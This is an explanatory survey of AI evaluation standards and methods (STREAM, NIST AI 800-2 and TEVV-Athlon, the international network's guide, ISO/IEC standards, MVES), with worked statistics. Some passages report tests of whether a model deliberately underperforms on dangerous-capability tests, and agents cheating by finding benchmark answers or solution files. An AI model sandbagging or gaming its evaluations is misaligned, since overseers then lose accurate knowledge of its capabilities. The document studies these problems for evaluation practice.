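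Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, shows how hard it would be to detect STREAM's influence. It doesn't list STREAM among its references, but it contains much of what the standard calls for. Meta names the model versions it tested, including one without safety training that it used when refusals would have distorted the results. It reports 95% confidence intervals. It ran the virology test in SecureBio's recommended format, where Muse Spark scored 49.7%, and compared the result with an expert baseline. It also discloses that its ProtocolQA score covers only the questions the model attempted, so comparing that score with another company's could easily be misleading.

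The report still has gaps by STREAM's standards. For the virology test, a chart shows the experts' performance as a dotted line, but the accompanying text doesn't give the number of experts or their qualifications. Under STREAM, citing the original paper for these details wouldn't be enough.

Meta may have adopted these practices independently of STREAM. SecureBio's recommendation for the virology test would be enough to explain the choice of format. Reed and colleagues also had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed over time, so later reports might score better even if nobody had read the standard. The same difficulty arose with the NeurIPS checklist, but STREAM has a possible comparison group. Because it covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, someone could score the cybersecurity tests in the same reports on similar criteria. If the chemical and biological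 sections improved faster than the cybersecurity sections after August 2025, that would be some evidence that STREAM helped. Nobody seems to have made this comparison yet.

Like CONSORT, STREAM covers only reporting. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can comply even if its evaluations are "highly flawed". They also say people shouldn't use the standard directly to judge whether a model is safe.

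Version 1 also has no criterion on whether the model recognised the test or deliberately did badly on it. Meta's report has sections on both. In some runs, Meta told Muse Spark that the results would affect its continued deployment, to see whether it would hide its biological knowledge. Meta didn't find sufficient evidence that the model underperformed on purpose, but it acknowledged that behavioural tests couldn't rule out a model sophisticated enough to underperform while making its results look credible.

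The benchmarks have also become less useful for ruling out danger. Muse Spark scored well above the expert baseline in virology, and Meta considers another test of chemical and biological knowledge largely saturated. Meta therefore classed the model as high risk before safeguards and released it on the basis of those safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that OpenAI had already treated GPT-5 as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. Once a company assumes that its model has dangerous knowledge, the case for release depends mainly on how well the safeguards work against a determined attacker. STREAM requires developers to describe the safeguards that were active during a capability test, but a report could satisfy every criterion while giving very little evidence that the released product's safeguards work.

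## The NIST and international network guides to automated evaluation

Unlike STREAM, two government guides from 2026 explain how to run a test. They cover automated tests, in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and grades its answers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released the first, NIST AI 800-2, as a draft in January, and the international network of ten government bodies released the second in July. Both are voluntary process models that set out the steps in order, starting with the purpose of the test.

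### NIST's draft, stage by stage

NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop AI systems, deploy them or test them for others. It has three stages, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the practices in each.

| Stage | Practice | What evaluators settle |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and benchmarks | 1.1 Define the objectives | What they want to know, and why |
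| | 1.2 Select benchmarks | Which existing tests would tell them |
| Implementation | 2.1 Design the protocol | Prompts, tools, scoring, number of trials |
| | 2.2 Write the code | How software carries out the protocol |
| | 2.3 Run the test and track results | Which settings produced which result |
| | 2.4 Debug | Whether faults distorted the score |
| Analysis and reporting | 3.1 Analyse the results | How uncertain the score is |
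| | 3.2 Share details and data | What other people can check |
| | 3.3 Qualify the claims | How far the result extends |

Suppose an insurer wants to choose between two models to answer customers' questions about their policies. Under Practice 1.1, it decides what it needs to know. The average share of correct answers may be a poor guide, because one wrong answer about fire cover could leave a customer's house uninsured. The draft lists measuring worst-case behaviour as an "emerging" practice. The insurer then looks for a suitable benchmark. A public reading-comprehension test would be cheap, but its passages aren't insurance policies, and the models may have seen the questions in training.

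The second stage starts with four principles for the protocol: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation. The insurer can't fully satisfy all four. Using the same prompt for both models makes them easier to compare, but it may suit one of them badly. Real customers' badly worded questions would make the test more realistic, but someone has to collect them and write the answers. More trials per question reduce uncertainty but cost more. The draft also suggests sensitivity analyses, in which evaluators vary something, such as the prompt, to see how much the score changes.

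In the third stage, evaluators calculate the uncertainty that arises because a model may answer the same question differently each time and because a different set of questions would have produced a different score. NIST warns that this calculation may leave out the effect of the prompt format or the test environment. A score with a narrow margin of error can still change by several points under another sensible prompt. Evaluators should consider publishing results for each question as well as the total, and the draft lists the release of full transcripts as another emerging practice. Finally, the insurer would limit its claim to something like "this version answered 87% of our questions correctly with this prompt", rather than saying that the model understands insurance.

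NIST doesn't seem to have finalized the draft. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and the network's guide still listed it as an initial public draft in July. NIST has since issued drafts on other subjects, including NIST (2026) on TEVV-Athlon in August and *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) in November. Other institutes already refer evaluators to AI 800-2, so it has some influence as a draft. Nobody seems to have counted how many evaluators follow it or studied whether those who do make fewer mistakes.

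### What the network's guide adds

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, who test other organisations' models, usually with benchmarks that someone else built. It closely follows the first two stages of the NIST draft and often refers readers to the draft for detail. This agreement isn't independent support for the draft, because CAISI hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego where members worked out their common positions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) also describes the result as reflecting CAISI's own work.

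The main addition is practical advice on elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation. A common mistake is to tune the prompt on the same questions that produce the final score. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, whichever of 20 prompts the evaluator uses. The best of the 20 scores will average about 87% by luck alone. If the evaluator reports only that score, readers will think the winning prompt brought out an ability that the others did not.

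To prevent this, the guide recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 questions | Seeing how the model behaves |
| Tuning | 70% to 80% | Choosing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20% to 30% | Producing the reported score |

Evaluators shouldn't look at the last set until they have finished tuning. They should also record every change to the protocol, why they made it and how it affected the score, along with the settings they tried and rejected. A reader could then see, for example, that an evaluator tried 20 prompts on one model and two on another.

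The guide calls for similar records of the runs. Evaluators number each version of the test and log the model version, the hosting company, the settings and the exact version of the code. They label debugging runs and the final run so that nobody later confuses them. They keep the grader's logs as well as the model's. They begin with small runs, which take little compute and can show whether the software is cutting answers short.

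Debugging continues throughout the test. Evaluators read transcripts, especially those of failures and odd results, to look for refusals, formatting errors and cheating, such as searching online for the benchmark's answers. A language model can scan transcripts when there are too many to read, but people need to check a sample of its findings. Evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean that the hosting company is running a degraded copy of the model. This check is sensible, but an evaluator who looks for bugs only when the scores disagree will miss any bug that brings them closer together.

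The guide doesn't cover red-teaming, uplift studies, expert assessment, tests of how a model tends to behave, or how to build a benchmark. It also excludes agents, although much of its advice applies to them and some of its examples of cheating, such as finding a solution file in the test environment, are typical of agents. For these tests, it points to other documents, including the NIST draft and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

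The guide also treats interpreting results as out of scope, and its only counterpart to NIST's third stage is a short instruction to report uncertainty. Third-party evaluators probably need help with interpretation most, because their clients want to know whether a score is good enough for some purpose or better than a rival's. The guide also gives no advice on which steps a small team should drop when it can't do them all. A companion post from INESIA, the French institute, suggests that evaluators identify the decision their work will inform and start with light tests, then run deeper ones only if the first results are worth pursuing.

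### How much a score of 83% can show

ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and puts the 95% confidence interval at 74% to 89%. The Wilson formula, a standard method for percentages, gives the same range. If *p* is the share of correct answers, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

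With *p* = 0.83 and *n* = 100, this becomes (0.849 ± 0.076) ÷ 1.038, or 74.5% to 89.1%. The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. If evaluators drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate on the whole pool. (ISED describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a new set of questions. That is slightly too narrow, because the new score would be subject to luck as well as the old one.)

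A simpler formula, *p* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 75.6% to 90.4% here, which is close to the Wilson interval. But it is unreliable for scores near 100%, where many current models score. For a model with 100 correct answers out of 100, it gives a margin of error of zero, which implies that the model could never fail. The Wilson interval for the same result is 96.3% to 100%.

These intervals are wider when there are fewer questions, and the network's three-way split leaves fewer for the final score. If a model scored about 83% on all 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond, the interval would be roughly 77% to 87%. With only 49 questions kept for the final score, it would be roughly 71% to 91%. The split removes a bias but makes the result less precise. The guide describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and on a benchmark this small an evaluator might do better to tune on questions from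 outside it.

If a second model scores 87 on the same 100 questions, its interval is 79.0% to 92.2%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's. ISED concludes that there may be no statistical reason to think the second model is better. That conclusion is right in this case, but the overlap doesn't establish it. Each interval allows for the chance that the sample contained unusually easy or hard questions, and because both models answered the same questions, much of that luck affected them equally.

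A paired comparison deals with this by looking at the questions one at a time:

| | Second model correct | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model correct | 79 | 4 |
| First model wrong | 8 | 9 |

The models agree on 88 questions, so only the other 12 help show which is better. The second model wins those 8 to 4. If the models were equally good, each of the 12 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 39% of the time. The evidence that the second model is better is therefore very weak. Its estimated lead is 4 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions would have given a margin of about 10 points.

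If the same pattern held on 1,000 questions, the difference between the models would be real, but an evaluator who relied on overlapping intervals would dismiss it. The intervals would be 80.5% to 85.2% and 84.8% to 88.9%, which still overlap slightly. But of the 120 questions that only one model answered correctly, the second model would get 80, and a model no better than the first would do that less than once in a thousand tries.

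Readers can do this calculation only if they know which questions each model got right. Two reports that give only overall scores, such as 83% and 87%, don't include that information, which is a good reason to follow NIST's suggestion and publish results for each question.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Evaluators often publish an interval without saying whether it describes the model's performance on the benchmark or on questions in general. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on all the questions that could have been included. NIST published this work as AI 800-3 in February 2026.

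The difference affects how much evaluators gain from repeating a test. A model that always answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, always fails 4 and has an even chance on each of the remaining 26 would have a long-run score of 83%. The table gives approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| What the evaluator wants to know | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on these 100 questions | ±5.0 | ±1.6 | 0 |
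| Performance on all similar questions | ±7.4 | ±5.6 | ±5.4 |

Repeated runs eventually remove all the uncertainty about a model's performance on the benchmark, but an evaluator needs more questions to learn how the model would handle those outside it. The usual calculation from a single run gives ±7.4, which is correct for the second row and too wide for the first. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider pool.

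A buyer nearly always cares about the wider pool of questions. The calculation assumes that the benchmark resembles a random sample from that pool, but benchmark writers rarely choose questions at random. The margins in the table don't account for the chance that the benchmark's questions differ from the buyer's.

Keller and colleagues also propose a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each AI model has an ability *a*, each question has a difficulty *d*, and the probability *P* of a correct answer follows from the difference:

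log(*P* ÷ (1 − *P*)) = *a* − *d*

A model with an 83% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty would have a 64% chance on a question one unit harder. The method assumes that question difficulties follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve, and estimates the models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together from all the results.

Keller and colleagues tested this on simulated data and on results from 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to ordinary averages, and on GPQA-Diamond the intervals were narrower. The added precision depends on further assumptions. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, but if the assumptions are badly wrong, a narrow interval will be misleading.

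The difficulty estimates may be more useful than the narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, the chemistry questions were harder for the models than those in physics and biology. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and models, or the labels are unreliable. A question that almost every strong model fails may also have a wrong answer key, so evaluators can use the estimates to choose which questions to check first.

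The method can also show that identical averages have different causes. A group of the models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and one about whether logical arguments are valid. The models tended to get a given table question either always right or always wrong, while their answers to the same argument question varied more from run to run. A user could learn to avoid the kind of table question that a model fails, but would have much less warning of a bad answer about an argument.

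### Comments on the draft

CAISI said it didn't plan to publish the comments on AI 800-2, so the public can read only the ones that commenters released themselves. NIST doesn't seem to have responded publicly to any of the comments.

Researchers at Princeton University, two of whom co-wrote REFORMS, approve of the three stages but want reliability to be an objective alongside capability. They divide reliability into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way each time, whether it handles small changes in its conditions, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do.

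Two agents that each complete 70% of 100 tasks can illustrate their first concern. One always fails the same 30 tasks, and the other has a 70% chance of completing each task. Over five runs, the number the Princeton team uses, the first agent completes the same 70 tasks every time. The second completes only about 17 tasks in all five runs (0.7⁵ is 0.168). A company could give a person the 30 tasks the first agent fails, but it wouldn't know which of the second agent's results to check.

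The evidence comes from the team's study of 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often recovered from technical faults such as a timeout but failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The team also found that faulty answer keys in τ-bench distort some measures of reliability, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the key is wrong. Almost every agent's score for predicting its own failures improved once the team used only verified tasks.

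The researchers describe these findings as preliminary, and the framework they recommend is their own. Running each task five times under several wordings, as they propose, could also multiply the cost of a test by ten or more. Still, the draft already lists the number of trials as a setting, so recommending several trials whenever the result will inform a decision about unsupervised use would be a small change. The network's guide cites the same research but leaves agent reliability out of scope.

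A coalition of 18 civil-rights and civil-society organisations objected to a different part of the draft. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) describes applying the draft to a test of whether several language models, when recommending houses to buyers, would steer them towards different areas because of their race. The Alliance found that the most important decisions came in the first stage, where the draft has no explicit guidance on discrimination, so an evaluator could follow every later practice carefully and never test for discrimination.

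The coalition wants Practice 1.1 to cover two kinds of discrimination in areas such as housing, lending and employment. One is treating people differently because of their group, as when a model recommends different houses to two buyers who differ only in race. The other is applying the same rule to everyone but producing worse results for one group, as can happen when a model relies on postcodes in a segregated city. Under Practice 1.2, evaluators would document whether their benchmark can detect either problem. The letter also calls for higher standards in high-stakes areas and for monitoring after release.

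Some of these requests don't suit the document. NIST can't make an assessment mandatory in voluntary guidance, and monitoring after release is outside the scope of a guide to benchmarks. The request about objectives is much stronger, because most benchmarks measure capability, and a guide that begins with existing benchmarks may lead evaluators to measure whatever is available. The housing test is a rare account of someone using the draft. Manual checks found invented content and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The team also worried that a company might withdraw the model it used as a grader, which would break the test, so it asked NIST to recommend a plan for replacing a withdrawn grader. The letter gives no scores, so readers can't tell whether the draft improved the test.

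### Whether institutes get matching results

If shared methods make evaluations reproducible, institutes that share a method should get the same score. The network has published three joint exercises, which show what happens when skilled teams try to coordinate. All three took place before the network's guide came out, so they can't show whether the guide works.

In the first joint test, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B in late 2024. The teams met weekly and recorded their settings. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the test and was published under the network's original name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that can't be answered from the passage. Its F1 score combines the share of the model's answer that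 is correct with the share of the correct answer that the model gave.

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 (F1) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, yet their first results were more than five points apart. They exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and the way each program extracted the final answer. After the teams fixed these problems, the results from Singapore and the US, which had used the same eight examples, were 0.2 points apart.

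The UK's score remained 1.6 points below the US's. The published margins of error are about the size of one standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, and they mostly account for chance in which questions a benchmark contains. Both teams used the same questions, so that kind of chance can't explain the gap. The UK's choice of examples might explain it, as might random variation between runs or some other difference in the protocol. The gap hardly matters for most purposes, but developers have announced new models with smaller improvements.

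On SQuAD2.0, the institutes kept the same broad strategy but deliberately varied the prompts, and their scores spread over more than nine points. Agreeing on a benchmark and a general approach is therefore not enough to get matching results. The exercise suggests that teams can get them if they share code and logs, but it involved one model and one easy benchmark. It also depended on weekly meetings, which an outside team with only a published report wouldn't have.

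The second exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, examined whether results change with the language of the test (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025). The third, in July 2025, tested agents. It was the largest, and all the members except the US took part.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the third exercise tested, in nine languages, whether agents would leak private information or assist with fraud. Singapore ran the main tests, and other institutes translated the tasks and marked the results in their own languages. This arrangement improves language coverage, but it can't show whether two institutes would independently get the same score.

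UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that one grading model disagreed with human markers on about 23% of cases and another on about 28%. For most languages, the models were more lenient than the human markers. If the first model's disagreements were all failures that it passed, an agent that behaved safely 40% of the time would appear safe 63% of the time. The true rate of disagreement may be higher, because the human markers could see the graders' verdicts, which may have influenced them.

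The other half of the exercise covered cyberattacks. The UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models on two benchmarks with the same baseline settings: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. They then changed the settings one at a time. One model got worse as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. On 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, the agents had run into bugs in the virtual machine. The scores therefore probably understate what the tested models could do, although a stronger agent might have worked around the bugs.

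Shared settings would have reproduced those bugs at every institute. UK AISI's summary doesn't report how closely the three baselines matched, so the 2024 exercise remains the clearest evidence on agreement between institutes.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the network's only African member, progressed from marking answers to writing new fraud tasks, but there is no record of it running a model. The exercises therefore provide no evidence that Kenya could have repeated the tests, though they don't prove that it couldn't. A third-party evaluator with a good guide but little computing power or access to models may be in the same position.

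### What to disclose, and to whom

Canada's AI safety institute wrote ISED's post on disclosure as a companion to the network's guide, and it covers much of the reporting that the guide omits. The hypothetical Team A, which tested model M on 200 chemistry questions, could meet its five-part minimum fairly briefly:

| Part | Team A's disclosure |
|---|---|
| Intent | To compare M with last year's models, not to predict its value to chemists |
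| Method | 200 short-answer questions; a program marks answers and rejects any without units; staff checked 50 of its marks |
| Specifications | The dated version of M, its host, the prompt and temperature; no tools |
| Limits | 74%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 80%; ten questions contain misprints |
| Conflicts of interest | M's developer gave the team free access |

ISED asks evaluators for more detail where it affects the result, such as the date and languages of the questions, and the prompt and version of any model used as a grader. It also asks them to report whether a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models all score too high to be distinguished. Disclosure should be proportionate to the risk, so a test of a homework helper needs less disclosure than a test of a model that might assist with weapons.

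The right amount of detail also depends on who will read it. ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the developer or owner of the system. For a test of whether people can break a model's safeguards, the division might look like this:

| Audience | What evaluators might share |
|---|---|
| The public | The general type of attack, the number of attempts and the success rate |
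| Trusted bodies | The methods of attack, through a secure channel |
| The developer | The exact prompts and the model's replies, so that it can repair the weakness |

This arrangement lets a trusted body check a claim that the public can't verify. STREAM's attestations rely on the same idea, but ISED doesn't require evaluators to disclose publicly who has seen the withheld material. Adding that would take one sentence and let readers judge how much outside scrutiny the test had received.

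ISED also recommends keeping part of every test set private, as a check on the public part. If evaluators divide the questions at random and a model scores 90% on the public half and 75% on the private half, it has probably seen the public questions or very similar ones. ISED thinks evaluators need to withhold a large share of the questions, because developers can use released ones to generate similar questions for training. How large that share should be is still under debate.

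ISED points evaluators to a report template from the US centre, CAISI. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, network members agree that templates help evaluators make their work transparent and repeatable, and that a report should describe each evaluation separately and give its main findings in language policymakers can follow. However, participants at the San Diego meeting couldn't agree on how flexible a template should be. Fixed fields for the prompt, the temperature and the number of questions would suit GPQA-Diamond, but a red-teamer who improvises attacks has no fixed prompt or set of questions to enter.

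## TEVV-Athlon and other process models for whole AI systems

An insurer that follows AI 800-2, NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks, can learn which of two models answers more questions about its policies correctly. But its customers will use a whole assistant, which also searches the insurer's documents, passes some questions to staff and shows its answers on a screen that people can misread. Problems in these other parts can make the system bad even when the model is good, while sensible checks can help a mediocre model do well.

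NIST uses the term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation) for the whole activity of checking an AI system. In software engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. For example, an assistant built to quote policies word for word could pass verification but fail validation if customers can't understand the wording.

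Some researchers use the term "TEVV" more narrowly than NIST, which applies it to any activity that provides evidence about whether a system meets an organisation's goals. The survey *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025) ties TEVV to formal software verification and to guarantees of minimum or average performance. Such guarantees require a deep understanding of how a system works, which people often lack for general-purpose AI. The survey found that TEVV in this sense was one of the rarest approaches at recent AI venues.

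### NIST's TEVV-Athlon

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces the draft of AI 200-2, a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. NIST wants it to work for everything from statistical models to agents. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts the method with "one-size-fits-all tests". Marks's *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (2026) names the stages. The table's last column applies them to the hypothetical insurer.

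| Stage | What the organisation does | The insurer's output |
|---|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | States its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them | "Shorten phone queues without misleading anyone about their cover" |
| Define and construct | Decides what to measure and how | A plan for three tests |
| Apply and measure | Runs the tests | Marked answers, logs and questionnaires |
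| Synthesize and interrogate | Interprets the results for a decision | Advice on which questions the assistant should handle |

The finished assessment is called a TEVV-Athlon. NIST explains that it uses a set of Events and Tools to produce data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. An Event is, roughly, an occasion when people test the system, and a Tool is an instrument for collecting or scoring the data. *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework*, a university notice from UMBC, describes Blocks as "targeted measurement domains".

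The draft includes an example assessment and practical guidance. A simpler one for the insurer, with invented results, might look like this:

| Block | Event | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The assistant answers 300 past questions | Staff mark the answers against the policies | 282 correct (94%) |
| Knowing when to ask for help | It receives 60 questions that the policies don't settle | A program counts the handovers to staff | 39 handed over (65%) |
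| Customer understanding | 50 customers ask about made-up accidents | A short quiz on whether they are covered | 31 correct (62%) |

If the insurer saw only the 94%, it would probably launch the assistant. The other results suggest that many customers would misunderstand their cover even when the assistant's answer was accurate. The insurer might therefore let the assistant explain claim forms and have staff answer questions about cover. Averaging the three percentages would not help the insurer make that decision.

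According to Marks, the draft discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. If the insurer paid its developers a bonus for accuracy on the 300 past questions, they could raise the score by tuning the assistant to those questions without fixing the confusion about cover. NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including tests in real-world conditions.

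NIST (2025) had already combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing in a pilot of its ARIA programme, which studies the risks and effects of AI. The pilot collected expert judgements and users' impressions of the systems, and put them together in "measurement trees" that an organisation can customise. However, the pilot can't show whether an organisation without NIST's staff could design a good assessment from a written guide.

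The comment period for the TEVV-Athlon draft closed on 6 October 2026. NIST had asked, among other things, how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), so those definitions may change. NIST reserved the right to publish the comments but doesn't seem to have done so, and commenters don't seem to have published their own copies. AI 200-2 still appears to be an initial public draft, and no organisation seems to have published an assessment that uses it.

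### CRISP-ML(Q)

TEVV-Athlon can be applied to an existing system. CRISP-ML(Q) covers an entire machine-learning project and includes evaluation as one of its phases.

It extends CRISP-DM, which a group of companies developed in the late 1990s for data mining, the search for useful patterns in large datasets. CRISP-DM has six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. It became popular, and in a 2014 poll by KDnuggets, a data-science website, 43% of respondents named it as their main method. However, readers who answer a poll about methods may be more interested in them than most.

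CRISP-DM ends when the model goes into use. A model that predicts insurance claims well one year may do badly the next if the weather or the price of repairs changes. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds a phase for monitoring and maintenance. It also merges the two phases on understanding the business and its data.

| Phase | What the team should have at the end |
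|---|---|
| Business and data understanding | Success criteria, a judgement of feasibility and a description of the data |
| Data preparation | A cleaned dataset, with a record of how the team made it |
| Modelling | A trained model that the team can produce again |
| Evaluation | Results on performance and robustness, compared with the success criteria |
| Deployment | A working system, tested under the conditions of use |
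| Monitoring and maintenance | Regular checks, and a decision on when to retrain |

The Q stands for quality assurance. In each phase, the team states its requirements, identifies what could go wrong and chooses a method to reduce that risk. During modelling, for instance, a result may depend on the random starting point of training, so the team can train the model several times from different starting points and report the average and spread of the results.

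Evaluation depends heavily on the first phase, in which the team sets success criteria for the business, the model and the budget. The insurer might want phone queues to fall by a third, at least 95% of answers to be correct, and the savings to exceed the running costs. If the model misses the criteria, the team returns to an earlier phase or ends the project. Setting the criteria before seeing the results matters here, as it does for the thresholds in STREAM.

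CRISP-ML(Q) fits a team that trains its own model. An insurer that rents a language model can't inspect the training data and may not be able to retrain the model. The monitoring phase is still useful to the insurer, perhaps more than to a team with its own model, because the supplier can change the product without notice.

### The ISO/IEC standards

Several documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) together cover much of the same material, though none is a complete process model by itself.

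| Standard | Question it helps to answer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | Which qualities should the system have? | A list of quality requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025) | How should a team plan and run the tests? | A test plan, test cases and a record of failures |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) | How should a team measure a classifier, a system that sorts things into categories? | Performance measures and the conditions behind them |

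ISO/IEC 25059 adapts a general model of software quality to AI. It adds qualities such as robustness, transparency, and an operator's ability to step in before the system does harm. TS 42119-2 applies ISO's existing software-testing standards to AI. Testers following it start from the risks, design test cases to address them, prepare the test environment, run the tests, and report what went wrong. Other parts of the 42119 series, published or planned, cover narrower subjects such as red-teaming.

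TS 4213 is the most mathematical of these. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, of which 20 are fraudulent, and its software flags 30 claims, including 15 of the fraudulent ones. Three common measures give very different impressions of it:

| Measure | Calculation | Flags 30 claims | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all claims sorted correctly | (15 + 965) ÷ 1,000 | 98% | 98% |
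| Precision: share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 15 ÷ 30 | 50% | undefined |
| Recall: share of fraudulent claims flagged | 15 ÷ 20 | 75% | 0% |

The software is no more accurate than a program that never flags anything. If two suppliers report recall, a shared standard ensures that they mean the same thing by it. But it doesn't make their figures comparable if they tested on different claims, since the fraud in one supplier's claims may have been easier to detect.

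NIST also wants to contribute a new international standard on TEVV, in a project separate from TEVV-Athlon. In 2025 NIST published an outline of a "zero draft", an early text that a US standards committee could propose to SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI. The standard would help people design a suitable approach for their own system, but would not give detailed instructions on methods. After handing the text over, NIST would have no more influence than a typical contributor. According to NIST slides from 2026, the zero draft was still in preparation.

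Industry groups commented on that outline in September 2025. TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, welcomed an overarching framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) called for guidance on general-purpose AI that extends the existing ISO/IEC standards without displacing them. It also objected that the outline mentioned models and systems without defining either. This is a serious gap because a team could test the model and believe it had tested the system.

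### The Minimum Viable Evaluation Suite

A small team that builds an application on someone else's model may have no time for a framework with six phases. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, proposes the Minimum Viable Evaluation Suite (MVES) for such teams. It uses a loop of four steps, which the team repeats whenever it changes a prompt or the supplier updates the model:

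1. Define what an acceptable answer is, and which failures would cost the most.
2. Test the application on a fixed set of inputs with known properties.
3. Diagnose the failures by sorting them into types.
4. Fix the prompt, the document search or the choice of model, then test again.

For the insurer, "accurate" might become three checks: every date matches the policy, a document supports every claim, and the assistant declines when the documents don't contain the answer. A program can do some of this checking. Drawing on earlier research, Commey gives rough costs per thousand evaluations of $1,000 or more for human evaluation, $10 to $50 for a language-model grader, and about one cent for an exact-match check, so it makes sense to automate what a program can judge and save people's time for qualities such as helpfulness.

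The records a team must keep depend on the application. Some applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they look up documents and answer from them.

| Tier | Failures it covers | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Core, for every application | Wrong format, faults caused by a new prompt | Test cases, prompt and model versions, automated checks, a sample reviewed by people |
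| RAG | Missed documents, unsupported claims, wrong citations | The correct source for each question, search logs, questions with no answer |
| Agentic | Misused tools, unsafe actions, poor recovery from errors | Tool logs, a trace of each task, records of approvals |

The RAG tier evaluates the search and the answer separately, so if the assistant gives a wrong answer, the team can see whether the search missed the right document or the model misread it. As a starting point to adjust, Commey suggests that the search should find about 80% of the relevant documents within its first five results.

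### How a better prompt made results worse

Commey tested the approach on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, running on a Mac mini. Each of the three tasks had 30 cases. In the extraction task, the model had to return information, such as invoice details, as JSON. In the RAG task, it had to answer from supplied text and cite it. The instruction task tested whether the model followed rules, such as those on length and when to refuse.

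Each model tried the tasks with a basic prompt and with four altered ones. A case passed only if the answer passed every check. One alteration, a short reminder to follow instructions, changed no result by more than two cases. The table shows the other three, with totals added for each model.

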